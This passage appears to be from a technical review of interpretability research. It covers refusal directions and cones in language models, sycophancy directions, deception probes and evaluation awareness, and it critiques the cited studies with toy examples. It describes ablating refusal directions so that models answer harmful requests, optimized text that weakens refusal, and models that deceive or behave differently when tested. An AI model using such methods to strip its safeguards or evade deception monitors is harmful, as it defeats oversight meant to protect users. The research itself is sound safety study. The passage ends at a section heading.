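A single direction *b* defines a line, with more refusal one way and less the other. Several perpendicular directions *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ define a subspace, which contains all their combinations, with positive or negative coefficients. A subspace cannot consist entirely of directions that cause refusal, because it also contains the opposite of each one. A cone can, because it allows only coefficients that are zero or positive:

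$$R_n = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \quad \text{without the zero vector}$$

With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. With five, it is 1/32 of the five-dimensional subspace. The difference *b*₁ − *b*₂ is in the subspace but not in the cone, and there is no reason to expect it to cause refusal, since adding *b*₁ promotes refusal while subtracting *b*₂ suppresses it. If refusal has a five-dimensional cone, then every direction in the cone controls refusal, not just the five basis vectors.

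Ablating *b* and ablating −*b* are the same operation, so reversing a direction matters only for steering. Combining directions with mixed signs matters for ablation too. For example, *b*₁ − *b*₂ is neither in the cone nor the reverse of any direction in it, and ablating it may leave refusal intact.

### Searching for an effect

Wollschläger and colleagues start with a random direction and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce a score called the loss. Their loss has three aims:

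- Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Ablating the direction should leave the model's responses to harmless requests unchanged.

They applied the method to seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On a test of harmful requests, ablating an optimized direction worked about as well as ablating the difference-of-means direction. On a scale where 100 means full compliance, Llama-3-8B scored 80.3 with the optimized direction ablated and 79.7 with the difference-of-means direction ablated. The corresponding scores for Gemma-2-9B were 76.8 and 79.1.

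Ablating the optimized directions did less damage to performance outside refusal. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ablating the difference-of-means direction lowered Gemma-2-2B's score by 8.0 points, while ablating the optimized one lowered it by 4.4. Wollschläger and colleagues report that the optimized directions reduced this loss by an average of 40 percent across the models. Much of the damage from the difference-of-means direction was therefore unnecessary for controlling refusal, as one would expect if a difference of means also contains other differences between the target set and the foil.

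The search still depends on a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. It also depends on the older difference-of-means direction, which the researchers used to generate the example answers and refusals that the optimized directions had to reproduce. They acknowledge that using the same examples throughout may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Cones of up to five dimensions

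To find a cone, the researchers optimize several perpendicular basis vectors together. At each step they compute the loss for the basis vectors and for directions sampled evenly from the cone, update the basis, and then make its vectors perpendicular again. They include the basis vectors separately because these are the edges of the cone and tend to fail first.

They then sampled 256 directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew. In the Qwen2.5 family this happened at lower dimensions in smaller models, and in Gemma-2-2B the decline was pronounced at five dimensions. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since activations contain 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter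 Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Steering was less sensitive to cone dimension than ablation, and in the Qwen2.5 models most directions still induced refusal even when they came from high-dimensional cones.

The number five depends on how weak a direction's effect on refusal can be before the direction stops counting, so it is not a precise measurement. When the researchers found no basis whose vectors all controlled refusal effectively, they kept the basis whose sampled directions worked best, so some of the cones may include basis vectors that do not control refusal effectively.

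Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether different directions in a cone affect different prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, they sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With few samples, this worked better than sampling several replies under a single direction and keeping the best one, but the advantage disappeared with many samples. They conclude that the directions capture complementary aspects of refusal. But any small change to an intervention may change which prompts it works on, so slightly perturbed copies of one direction would have been a fairer comparison.

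### One direction can look like five

Suppose refusal depends only on how far an activation extends along one direction *q*. If *q* is the sum of five mutually perpendicular unit vectors, divided by √5, then each of the five has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *q*. This is the highest value all five can share, because their squared cosines with *q* add up to at most 1.

Steering with any of the five perpendicular directions moves the activation 0.45 times as far along *q* as steering with *q* itself, so each has the full effect on refusal at about 2.2 times the strength. A researcher who relied on steering would find five directions that all cause refusal, although the model has only one mechanism.

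Ablation is a stricter test because it removes a share of the component along *q* equal to the square of the cosine, as in the earlier single-source case. Here it removes 0.45², or 20 percent, leaving 80 percent.

The mixtures work too. Suppose the directions *v*ᵢ have length one and positive cosines *c*ᵢ with *q*. A mixture is never longer than the sum of its parts, so for non-negative weights

$$\cos\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i v_i,\; q\Big) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i c_i}{\lVert \sum_i \lambda_i v_i \rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i c_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \;\ge\; \min_i c_i$$

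A mixture of directions is therefore at least as close to *q* as the farthest direction in it, and a single mechanism can produce an entire cone. The table extends the example to cones of other sizes, always with *q* at the center. The last column is an average over directions sampled evenly from the cone.

| Dimensions | Cosine of each edge with *q* | Left after ablating an edge | Left after ablating a sampled direction |
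|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 67% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 75% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 80% | 29% |

In these figures, as in the published results, the edges fail first, the weakest directions get worse as the dimension grows, and steering works more widely than ablation. Sampling from the cone also hides the weakness of the edges, because most samples lie nearer the center.

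The example does not explain why larger models support larger cones or how much of *q* one must remove before refusal stops. In a real network, a later layer that receives a weaker refusal signal may also pass on less of it, so removing 20 percent at first could end up removing much more. To distinguish one mechanism from five, one could subtract from each edge its component along the center of the cone and test what is left. If *q* were the only mechanism, the remainder would have no effect on refusal.

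### Representational independence

Removing one of two perpendicular directions from a layer's activations leaves the component along the other unchanged, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be exactly perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. They ran harmful instructions through the model with and without ablating one of the two directions, and at every layer measured the cosine between the last token's activation and the other direction. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

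They therefore define a stricter property. Two directions *u* and *v* are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos(x, u) = \cos(x_{\text{without } v},\, u) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x, v) = \cos(x_{\text{without } u},\, v)$$

Here *x* is the activation in a normal run, and *x*₍without *v*₎ is the activation in a run with *v* ablated throughout. To find such directions, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalizes the squared difference between the cosines on either side. In Gemma-2-2B, the resulting direction and the difference-of-means direction barely affected each other.

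They then searched for more directions, each independent of the difference-of-means direction and of the ones found before it. Ablating any of these reduced refusal significantly more than ablating a random vector did, but the effect declined with each new direction. Results varied widely between runs, so the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best.

In Gemma-2-2B, each additional independent direction ablated reduced refusal further, and ablating four together reduced it more than ablating the difference-of-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal rather than the same mechanism.

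A steady gain does not by itself support that conclusion. In the five-vector example, ablating one to five vectors leaves 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 percent of the single component, respectively. The independence requirement rules out some versions of the example, such as one where the middle layers read *q* and write it back more strongly. In that version, ablating one vector would weaken the other four downstream, and the measured cosines would change.

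The requirement allows separate signals to feed the same decision. For example, a model might give a request 3 points for a dangerous subject and 3 for hostile wording, and refuse when the total exceeds 4. Removing either signal leaves 3 points and stops the refusal, while adding enough of either to a harmless request causes a refusal. The signals are representationally independent and each controls refusal, but the model has only one rule for refusing. Signals could also combine in the last few layers without violating the requirement, because the researchers apply their loss term only to the first 90 percent of the layers. Extending it further constrains the model's output too much.

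They also tested whether prompts can change an independent direction or whether only interventions can. They optimized text appended to harmful requests to weaken the direction, and the model then complied 36 percent of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. This shows that prompts can affect the direction. It is weaker evidence that the direction caused the compliance, because the same optimization also pushed the model toward an agreeable reply.

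### What would connect cones to foils?

Wollschläger and colleagues found their cones by optimizing on one collection of harmful and harmless prompts. They did not vary the foil, so the dimensions of a five-dimensional cone do not correspond to five different foils. To connect cones with comparison across foils, one would compute refusal directions from several foils and test whether each direction, and each non-negative mixture of them, controls refusal.

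As with two foils, a weighted average of directions that share a target set is the direction given by a single foil blended in the same proportions. The cone between the foil directions is therefore the set of all directions that blending the foils can produce. Scaling each direction to length one changes the weights but not the cone.

Blending directions from several foils can also reduce the influence of each foil's peculiarities. Suppose the target set and five foils have offsets from a common center that are equally long and mutually perpendicular. A direction computed from one foil then has a cosine of 0.71 with the target set's offset. An equal blend of all five directions raises this to 0.91, because averaging shrinks the foils' contribution but leaves the target's unchanged. Blending does not remove flaws that all the foils share.

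Passing this test would provide little evidence about the number of mechanisms, because if one direction underlies refusal and every foil direction overlaps with it, all their mixtures must overlap with it too. The toy model from earlier passes because its foils BC and HC gave (4, 3) and (0, 3), and every direction between these increases the single refusal number. Failure would be more informative, because if two foil directions each controlled refusal but their mixture did not, the model could not be using a single linear signal.

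Researchers do not seem to have run this test in full. Joad and colleagues tested one blend, the mixed-source direction, but it mixes target sets instead of foils and is only one point in the cone. A baseline in Winninger's *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) comes closer. It groups harmful prompts by topic, computes a difference of means for each group, and picks the directions that are least alike. It then ablates them together, which removes every combination of them at once, so it does not show whether each mixture works on its own.

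### Several directions from one curved boundary

Winninger's own method starts with a classifier that learns to distinguish activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones. For any activation, one can compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere and so gives one direction. Winninger uses a classifier with a curved boundary, whose gradients differ from point to point, and combines them in a matrix:

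$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the perpendicular directions along which the output changes most. The method uses *M* to update the classifier's measure of distance, retrains the classifier, and repeats. This loop is called a "recursive feature machine" and the matrix an "average gradient outer product", which gives the method its name, RFM-AGOP. Winninger estimates that the method takes seconds on a laptop, while optimizing a cone takes hours.

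The foil is unusually well matched. The dataset has 720 pairs of prompts in four languages. For example, a request for a strategy to steal credit card details is paired with one about securing them. But the classifier learns only whether a prompt is harmful, so some of its directions may reflect recognizing harm rather than refusing.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three Qwen 3 models answered with one, three and five directions ablated. These models can write out their reasoning before replying. Without ablation, they answered at most 2 percent of the requests.

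| Source of the directions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (one only) | 51 | 7 | 6 |
| Topic directions | 45, 63, 91 | 2, 22, 37 | 0, 9, 12 |
| Refusal cone | 52, 56, 56 | 23, 28, 34 | not tested |
| RFM-AGOP | 52, 83, 92 | 20, 62, 73 | 6, 17, 19 |

Winninger concludes that a single direction is not enough in larger models. Size probably isn't the whole reason, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that one difference-of-means direction worked well in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, scoring 76.2. The newer models' training or their written reasoning may matter more. The comparison may also understate how well the cones work, since Winninger optimized them with written reasoning switched off.

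Steering gave different results. In Qwen3-8B, the leading eigenvector induced refusal. The second did so for some sentences but soon turned the output into nonsense, the third and fourth had almost no effect, and the fifth had none. Winninger calls the set a refusal cone, but Wollschläger and colleagues' definition requires every direction to also induce refusal, so at most the first two could qualify. Leaving out the leading eigenvector also made ablation much less effective. These results fit one main refusal direction with several supporting ones better than they fit five equal mechanisms.

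Ablating random directions had no effect on refusal in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, which shows that ablation in general does not stop refusal. But random directions carry little of the activations' variation, while Winninger's method starts partly from the directions along which activations vary most. Ablating high-variance directions unrelated to harm would be a better control. The scoring is also uncertain, since the two language models that judged the answers agreed 84 percent of the time, and Winninger considers measuring refusal the study's main problem.

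### The model before safety training as the foil

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, do change the foil. They keep the prompts fixed and compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses many harmful requests, with a later version given extra training against jailbreaks. The comparison shows what the extra training changed, and Pan and colleagues note that features the model already had, such as recognizing toxic content, may not appear in it.

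Instead of subtracting averages, they fit a linear map from each activation *x* before training to the corresponding activation after it, *Wx* + *b*. They then apply the singular value decomposition to *W* − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation as it is. The decomposition writes the part of the change that depends on the input as

$$(W - I)x = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\,(v_i \cdot x)$$

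The vectors *v*ᵢ, which Pan and colleagues call components, describe what the change responds to, and the vectors *u*ᵢ describe where it moves the activation. A difference of means between the two models would measure the average movement, including the constant *b*. Cosines between the components and ordinary refusal directions therefore need careful interpretation, because they compare different kinds of object. The components are also perpendicular to each other by construction, so this is not evidence that they reflect separate mechanisms.

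In later layers, one dominant component predicted refusals about as accurately as a refusal direction found by the earlier contrast method. Yet the refusal direction had a cosine near zero with each of the first 100 components. Pan and colleagues infer that the refusal direction combines many safety features. They could be right, since an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.1 with each. But a direction entirely outside the span of the components would also have cosines near zero. Measuring what fraction of the refusal direction's squared length falls within that span would distinguish the two cases.

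The smaller components responded to particular features of jailbreak prompts. At layer 14, one responded to words that set up a fictional scenario and another to mentions of ChatGPT. When the researchers removed a component associated with one family of jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing prompts from that family but still refused the others. When they removed the dominant component at layer 25, the model stopped refusing any of them.

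In one example, Pan and colleagues also traced how the components at layer 14 contribute to the dominant component at layer 25. The dominant component at layer 14 had a relevance of 0.52, while three smaller ones ranged from −0.11 to 0.09. In their account, the smaller components help the model recognize certain prompts and act partly through the dominant one, much as the two signals in the invented point system fed one rule.

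The number of smaller components may reflect the training data more than refusal. The researchers built the harmful examples partly by applying several kinds of jailbreak to the same requests, so a model could learn a separate cue for each kind. They expect more varied data to produce more directions. It is also unclear what the supervised version taught the model, because the main text describes it as training the model to refuse, but the appendix gives its target output as a label, "safe" or "unsafe". Its dominant component may therefore reflect how the model classifies a prompt rather than how it declines one.

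## What do several foils show about sycophancy and deception?

A well-matched foil for refusal is hard to find because whether a model refuses depends on what the request contains. Sycophancy is easier to match. If a model agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, researchers can compare that reply with its agreement when the user says 6. The model agrees with the user both times, but only agreement with the wrong answer is sycophantic. Deception is harder to match than sycophancy. Researchers mostly produce it by telling a model to lie, so the honest foil differs from the target set in its instructions as well as its honesty.

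### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, and in genuine agreement it repeats a true one. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user's claim is true. The questions came from nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts. To rule out ignorance, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80 percent of 50 samples when the user made no claim.

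For each behavior, the target set contained the examples that showed it, and the foil contained all the others. The researchers read the activations at the end of the reply. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and the researchers conclude that models represent the three behaviors separately.

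The two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the model's reply is true. Replies vary in three respects: whether the model agrees, whether the claim is true, and whether the reply is true. Any two of these determine the third (agreeing with a true claim, for example, always gives a true reply), so every foil for sycophantic agreement differs from it in exactly two respects.

| Foil for agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 | What differs |
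|---|---|
| Agreeing that it is 6 | Truth of the claim, truth of the reply |
| Answering 6 when the user says 5 | Agreement, truth of the reply |
| Answering 5 when the user says 6 | Agreement, truth of the claim |

None of these foils isolates deference to the user, and a foil made of all the other examples mixes all three. A further control would be to attribute the same false claim to someone other than the user.

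### What the angle between the two kinds measures

Let the average activation for each kind of reply be a common center plus or minus three vectors: *a* for agreement, *c* for a true claim and *t* for a true reply. Each vector is added if the property holds and subtracted if it does not. Any four averages can be written this way. If the four groups are equally large, subtracting the average of the other three gives

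$$v_{\text{genuine}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(a + c + t), \qquad v_{\text{sycophantic}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(a - c - t)$$

Let *s* = *c* + *t* be the combined truth signal. If it is perpendicular to *a*, then

$$\cos(v_{\text{genuine}}, v_{\text{sycophantic}}) = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert s\rVert^2}$$

The cosine therefore compares the lengths of two signals. A cosine of 0.99 means the agreement signal is about 14 times as long as the truth signal, and 0.07 means they are almost equally long. On this reading, Qwen3-30B represents agreement in its early layers and adds information about truth in the middle layers. Both kinds of agreement still contain the same vector *a* at layer 25, even though their directions are nearly perpendicular.

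The praise result is easier to interpret. The researchers varied praise independently of agreement and truth, so the effects of agreement and truth should cancel out of the praise direction. That direction has a low cosine with the directions for both kinds of agreement, which is good evidence that the model represents praise separately. However, the researchers created the praising replies by inserting compliments, so the direction may represent the presence of praise in a reply rather than an inclination to flatter.

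### Can each behavior change without the others?

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the models with each direction. In Qwen3-30B, the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviors averaged 1.0 point. The figures were 8.7 and 0.4 points for the genuine direction, and 9.3 and 0.4 for praise. Praise was less cleanly separated in Llama-3.1-8B, where the figures were 38.8 and 7.9 points.

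Steering could have looked just as selective between sycophantic and genuine agreement if the model had only one agreement signal. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Adding the sycophantic direction therefore could not raise agreement with true claims, and subtracting the genuine direction could hardly lower agreement with false ones.

A test on harder questions, adapted from the TruthfulQA benchmark, leaves more room for change. The unsteered model agreed with a false claim in 49.8 percent of its replies and with a true one in 6.2 percent. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered agreement with false claims by 4.5 points and with true claims by 0.2. Adding the genuine direction raised agreement with false claims by 0.9 points and with true claims by 2.9. The effects are small, but each direction mainly changed its own kind of agreement.

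One would expect this selectivity from a shared agreement signal and a shared truth signal. The sycophantic direction, *a* − *s*, pushes toward agreement and away from truth. Both pushes favor agreeing with the user's claim when it is false, but they oppose each other when it is true. The steering results are therefore evidence that a model can represent agreement and truth separately, but they do not show that it has separate mechanisms for agreeing with false and true claims.

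### A direction for sycophancy that also suppresses facts

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested the effect of leaving genuine agreement out of the foil. Using a common method for reducing sycophancy, the study subtracted Llama-3-8B's average activation when the model agreed with a user from its average when it disagreed, then added the resulting direction during generation.

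Buchan tested both sides of 25 topics in separate runs. For example, the user claimed in some runs that cats are better pets and in others that dogs are. Another topic was whether the Earth is flat or round. A model that agrees with both sides of a question of taste is probably deferring to the user. Llama did so on seven topics, agreeing with the user in 93 percent of runs. Steering cut its agreement on these topics by 89 percent.

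Steering also cut Llama's agreement by 20 percent on six well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that the moon landing was real. Excluding one fact that Llama accepted only 55 percent of the time before steering, the drop was 14 percent. Testing only false claims would not have revealed this side effect, because Llama hardly ever agreed that the Earth is flat, with or without steering.

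The choice of foil explains the side effect. If true and false claims are balanced on both sides, subtracting disagreement from agreement leaves only *a*, the general agreement signal, so the direction partly represents genuine agreement. Moving genuine agreement into the foil cancels *a* and leaves the difference between true and false claims.

A single mechanism could produce the large gap between 89 and 14 percent. Suppose a model's probability of agreeing is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), with a score *x* of 3 for a question of taste and 9 for a fact. Lowering both scores by 5 reduces agreement from 95 to 12 percent on the question of taste, but only from 99.99 to 98 percent on the fact. The starting rates look similar, especially with 20 runs per prompt, even though the fact's score is much higher.

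Buchan also found that activations for the two kinds of agreement occupy different subspaces. Their similarity was 0.15 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical), compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the sycophantic group is mostly about pets, drinks, seasons and music, while the factual group covers subjects such as vaccines and evolution. Random splits put every topic on both sides, so the lower similarity between the two groups may come from their different topics. Dividing each group by topic would give a fairer baseline.

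The two studies are compatible. Buchan steered at layer 8 of a 32-layer model and read the activations before the reply. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement nearly coincide in early layers. Depth may not be the whole explanation, since Buchan also found the same side effect at layer 16.

### Truth and polarity

Research on truth had already run into a similar problem. As in Vicidomini's later experiment, directions trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth Is Universal* (2024), added true and false negations to the data and found that two directions described the activations well:

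$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here *μ* is the average for the topic, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction *t*_G applies to both forms, while the polarity-dependent direction *t*_P reverses under negation.

Affirmative statements alone give a direction proportional to *t*_G + *t*_P, and more affirmative data cannot separate the two parts. Negated statements give *t*_G − *t*_P, so adding the two directions cancels *t*_P, the polarity-dependent part. The same algebra applies to the two kinds of agreement. If *t*_G and *t*_P are perpendicular, Vicidomini's cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated directions would mean that *t*_P is about 1.6 times as long as *t*_G.

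As with truth, directions for deception could disagree across contrast sets and still share a component that works on all of them.

### Sixteen instructions to deceive

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. Each training example is a prompt that asks for either honesty or deception, followed by a simple factual statement as the reply. The foil for a deceptive example is the same statement after an honest instruction. The researchers dropped the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the finished statement was true.

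They prepared a pair of prompts for each of sixteen types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets of replies from Gemma-2-9B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one. The probe from a standard pair of prompts averaged 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721.

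Choosing the best of the sixteen types for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Some of that gain comes from choosing on the test data, which would raise the score even if the probes differed only by chance. But different datasets do favor different probes. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance.

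The researchers also measured how strongly the probes' scores correlate across replies. The deception probes fell into three clusters, with one probe left over.

| Types of deception | Correlations within the cluster |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.52 to 0.90 |
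| Backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Counterfeit | Stands alone |

They infer that the sixteen prompts draw on a smaller number of directions for deceptive intent. However, two probes' scores can correlate strongly even when their directions are perpendicular. If activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along another, the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) give scores with a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. High correlations can therefore occur when the test replies vary mostly along one axis to which both probes are sensitive.

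The differences between clusters are also ambiguous. Each type of deception has only one pair of prompts, so two probes may differ because of their prompts' wording rather than the type of deception. The choice of prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes, but that figure combines the effects of wording and type. Using several differently worded pairs for each type would separate these effects.

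### Instructed and spontaneous deception

A model that deceives because its prompt tells it to may differ internally from one that deceives on its own. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt stated a fact and then asked about it. In the instructed setting, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt instead described an incentive to deceive, such as heavy fines if a factory's safety log reported an injury. Another language model judged whether these replies were honest.

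At layer 35, the fabrication directions computed from replies in the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 with each other, and the omission directions had a cosine of 0.44. Each setting had its own honest foil, so these values are better evidence of a common component than the similar values among refusal directions with a shared foil. In both settings, however, honest replies repeat the fact in the prompt and deceptive ones contradict it or leave it out. The directions may therefore partly reflect whether a reply matches its prompt, and the common component need not be deceptive intent.

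Probes transferred well between spontaneous and instructed deception, but not equally in both directions. Those trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed replies with 98 percent accuracy, while those trained on instructed deception reached at most 89 percent on spontaneous replies. The gap was much wider when the probes classified the type of deception. Probes trained on spontaneous replies classified 95 percent of instructed ones correctly, but those trained on instructed replies identified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions. The two settings therefore seem to share some information about the type of deception, but a probe trained only on instructed replies does not detect it in spontaneous ones.

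At the last prompt token, the cosines were close to zero. A probe trained there on spontaneous deception was barely better than chance, at 53 percent, so the spontaneous direction may have been mostly noise. The steering results count against that explanation. Subtracting the spontaneous direction found at this token made 86 percent of spontaneously fabricated replies honest, and subtracting the instructed direction made 97 percent honest. Random directions did so for 35 percent. Measuring each direction's split-half reliability would show how much noise lowered the cosines.

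### Role-play and instruction-following

Role-play is a stricter test because researchers can hold the prompt fixed. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role whose beliefs contradict the facts. The 15 roles, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, each had their own questions. The researchers tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, plus a version of one of them adapted to chat.

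In the original data, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a role prompt, so a probe can score well by detecting the role. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same role prompt. In another test, only the false answer followed the prompt's instructions. For example, if the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, the false answer was in square brackets and the true one was in round brackets.

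The table shows AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for five of the earlier probes and the researchers' own. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-played scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
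| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and false replies to one context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Making the prompts the same reversed the rankings of two probes that had looked accurate. Only one of the earlier probes scored above 0.5 on the compliance test. That probe, which contrasts answers to "Are you being deceptive?", had ranked answers the wrong way round in the original data. In most training data for these probes, the honest answer is probably also the one that complies with the model's instructions or training.

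The researchers' probe is a single direction trained on true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, and on questions where the prompt requires the wrong answer. Those questions separate compliance from truth, just as negated statements separate polarity from truth. The probe's perfect compliance score is partly expected, because the training data address that problem. Its role-play scores, at least 0.90 on all three models, are more informative because the training data contained no roles. Other confounders remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two others, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role prompt.

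### A weak principal component does not make deception multidimensional

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction. Kumar compared the replies that four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, gave under honest and deceptive instructions. Probes trained on the leading principal components of the activations, the directions of greatest variance, showed that one component was not enough.

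| Input to the probe | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 component | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 5 components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 components | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Whole activation | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The conclusion does not follow, because a linear probe's weights form a single direction. The last row therefore shows that one direction separates the two sets almost perfectly. The probe with five components also combines them into one direction before classifying. The table compares a direction chosen for its variance with directions chosen to separate the sets.

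Suppose activations hold two numbers. One depends on the topic and has a variance of 25. The other averages 1 for deceptive replies and −1 for honest ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group and a total variance of 1.25. The leading component is then the topic, which has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting deception. Adding the other component raises the AUROC to 0.998. Only the second number carries information about deception, but deception seems to need two dimensions because the topic component is counted first.

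Kumar also tested whether any component of the paired differences between deceptive and honest activations was larger than chance, and found no such component in any model. The chance baseline came from flipping the signs of randomly chosen differences. But if the analysis centers the data, as principal component analysis normally does, it first subtracts the average difference, which is the difference-of-means direction. Random flips make that average nearly zero, so centering removes almost nothing from the flipped data. The real components can then hardly ever exceed the baseline, however strong the deception direction is. The published ratios fit this explanation, since none is above 1.

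Transfer between datasets is better evidence that the contrasts differ. Probes trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.15 to 0.75 on replies that contradicted the model's own beliefs. The 0.15 came from the largest model, where the probe ranked the two kinds of reply the wrong way round in about 85% of pairs. Retraining the probes at a layer suited to the new dataset did not improve the scores overall. These failures show that the trained directions differ, but they do not rule out a common direction that a probe trained on all the datasets might find.

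It is also unclear whether the instructed-lie probes detect lying. In 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the right answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models scored 0.998 or higher both on these examples and on successful lies. These probes evidently respond to the instruction, or to an intention it creates, rather than to whether the reply is false.

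### How the verdicts differ

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean at least two things, praise and agreement. The directions for these are nearly perpendicular in five models, and in the three models that researchers steered, they could change either one with much less effect on the other. Sycophantic and genuine agreement are harder to separate, because both seem to use a general agreement signal. Agreement may become sycophantic through the way this signal combines with information about truth, so an intervention that targets agreement alone will also suppress correct answers.

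The evidence does not yet show whether models have a single mechanism for deception. Directions from different datasets often fail to transfer, but the datasets also differ in instructions, roles and compliance. One probe trained on better-balanced data worked across 15 roles. Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the target set. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer the model gives while playing a flat-earther as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as an assistant. Natarajan and colleagues count it as an error when a probe flags harmless role-play. A direction that fit one definition would fail the other, even if the model had a single mechanism for deceiving.

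## Can every foil share the same flaw?

Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier lie detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, and all but one tended to favor compliant answers over true ones, even though researchers had built them from different data. Contrasts built in different ways can therefore agree because they share a flaw.

Suppose the behavior adds a vector *b* to the target texts and an irrelevant property, such as their layout, adds *x*. Each foil lacks both and has its own offset *f*ₖ, so the direction from foil *k* to the targets is *b* + *x* − *f*ₖ. Neither averaging over many foils nor splitting the target set removes *x*. If *b* and every *f*ₖ have length 1, *x* has length 3, and all these vectors are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between any two directions is 10/11, or 0.91. Without the behavior, it would still be 9/10, or 0.90.

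This problem is well documented for evaluation awareness, a model's representation of being tested. Safety researchers care about it because a model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use. The target set is usually questions from benchmarks (standardized tests for models), and the foil is usually messages from chat logs. Benchmark questions often have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, that chat messages rarely share.

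### Crossing format with context

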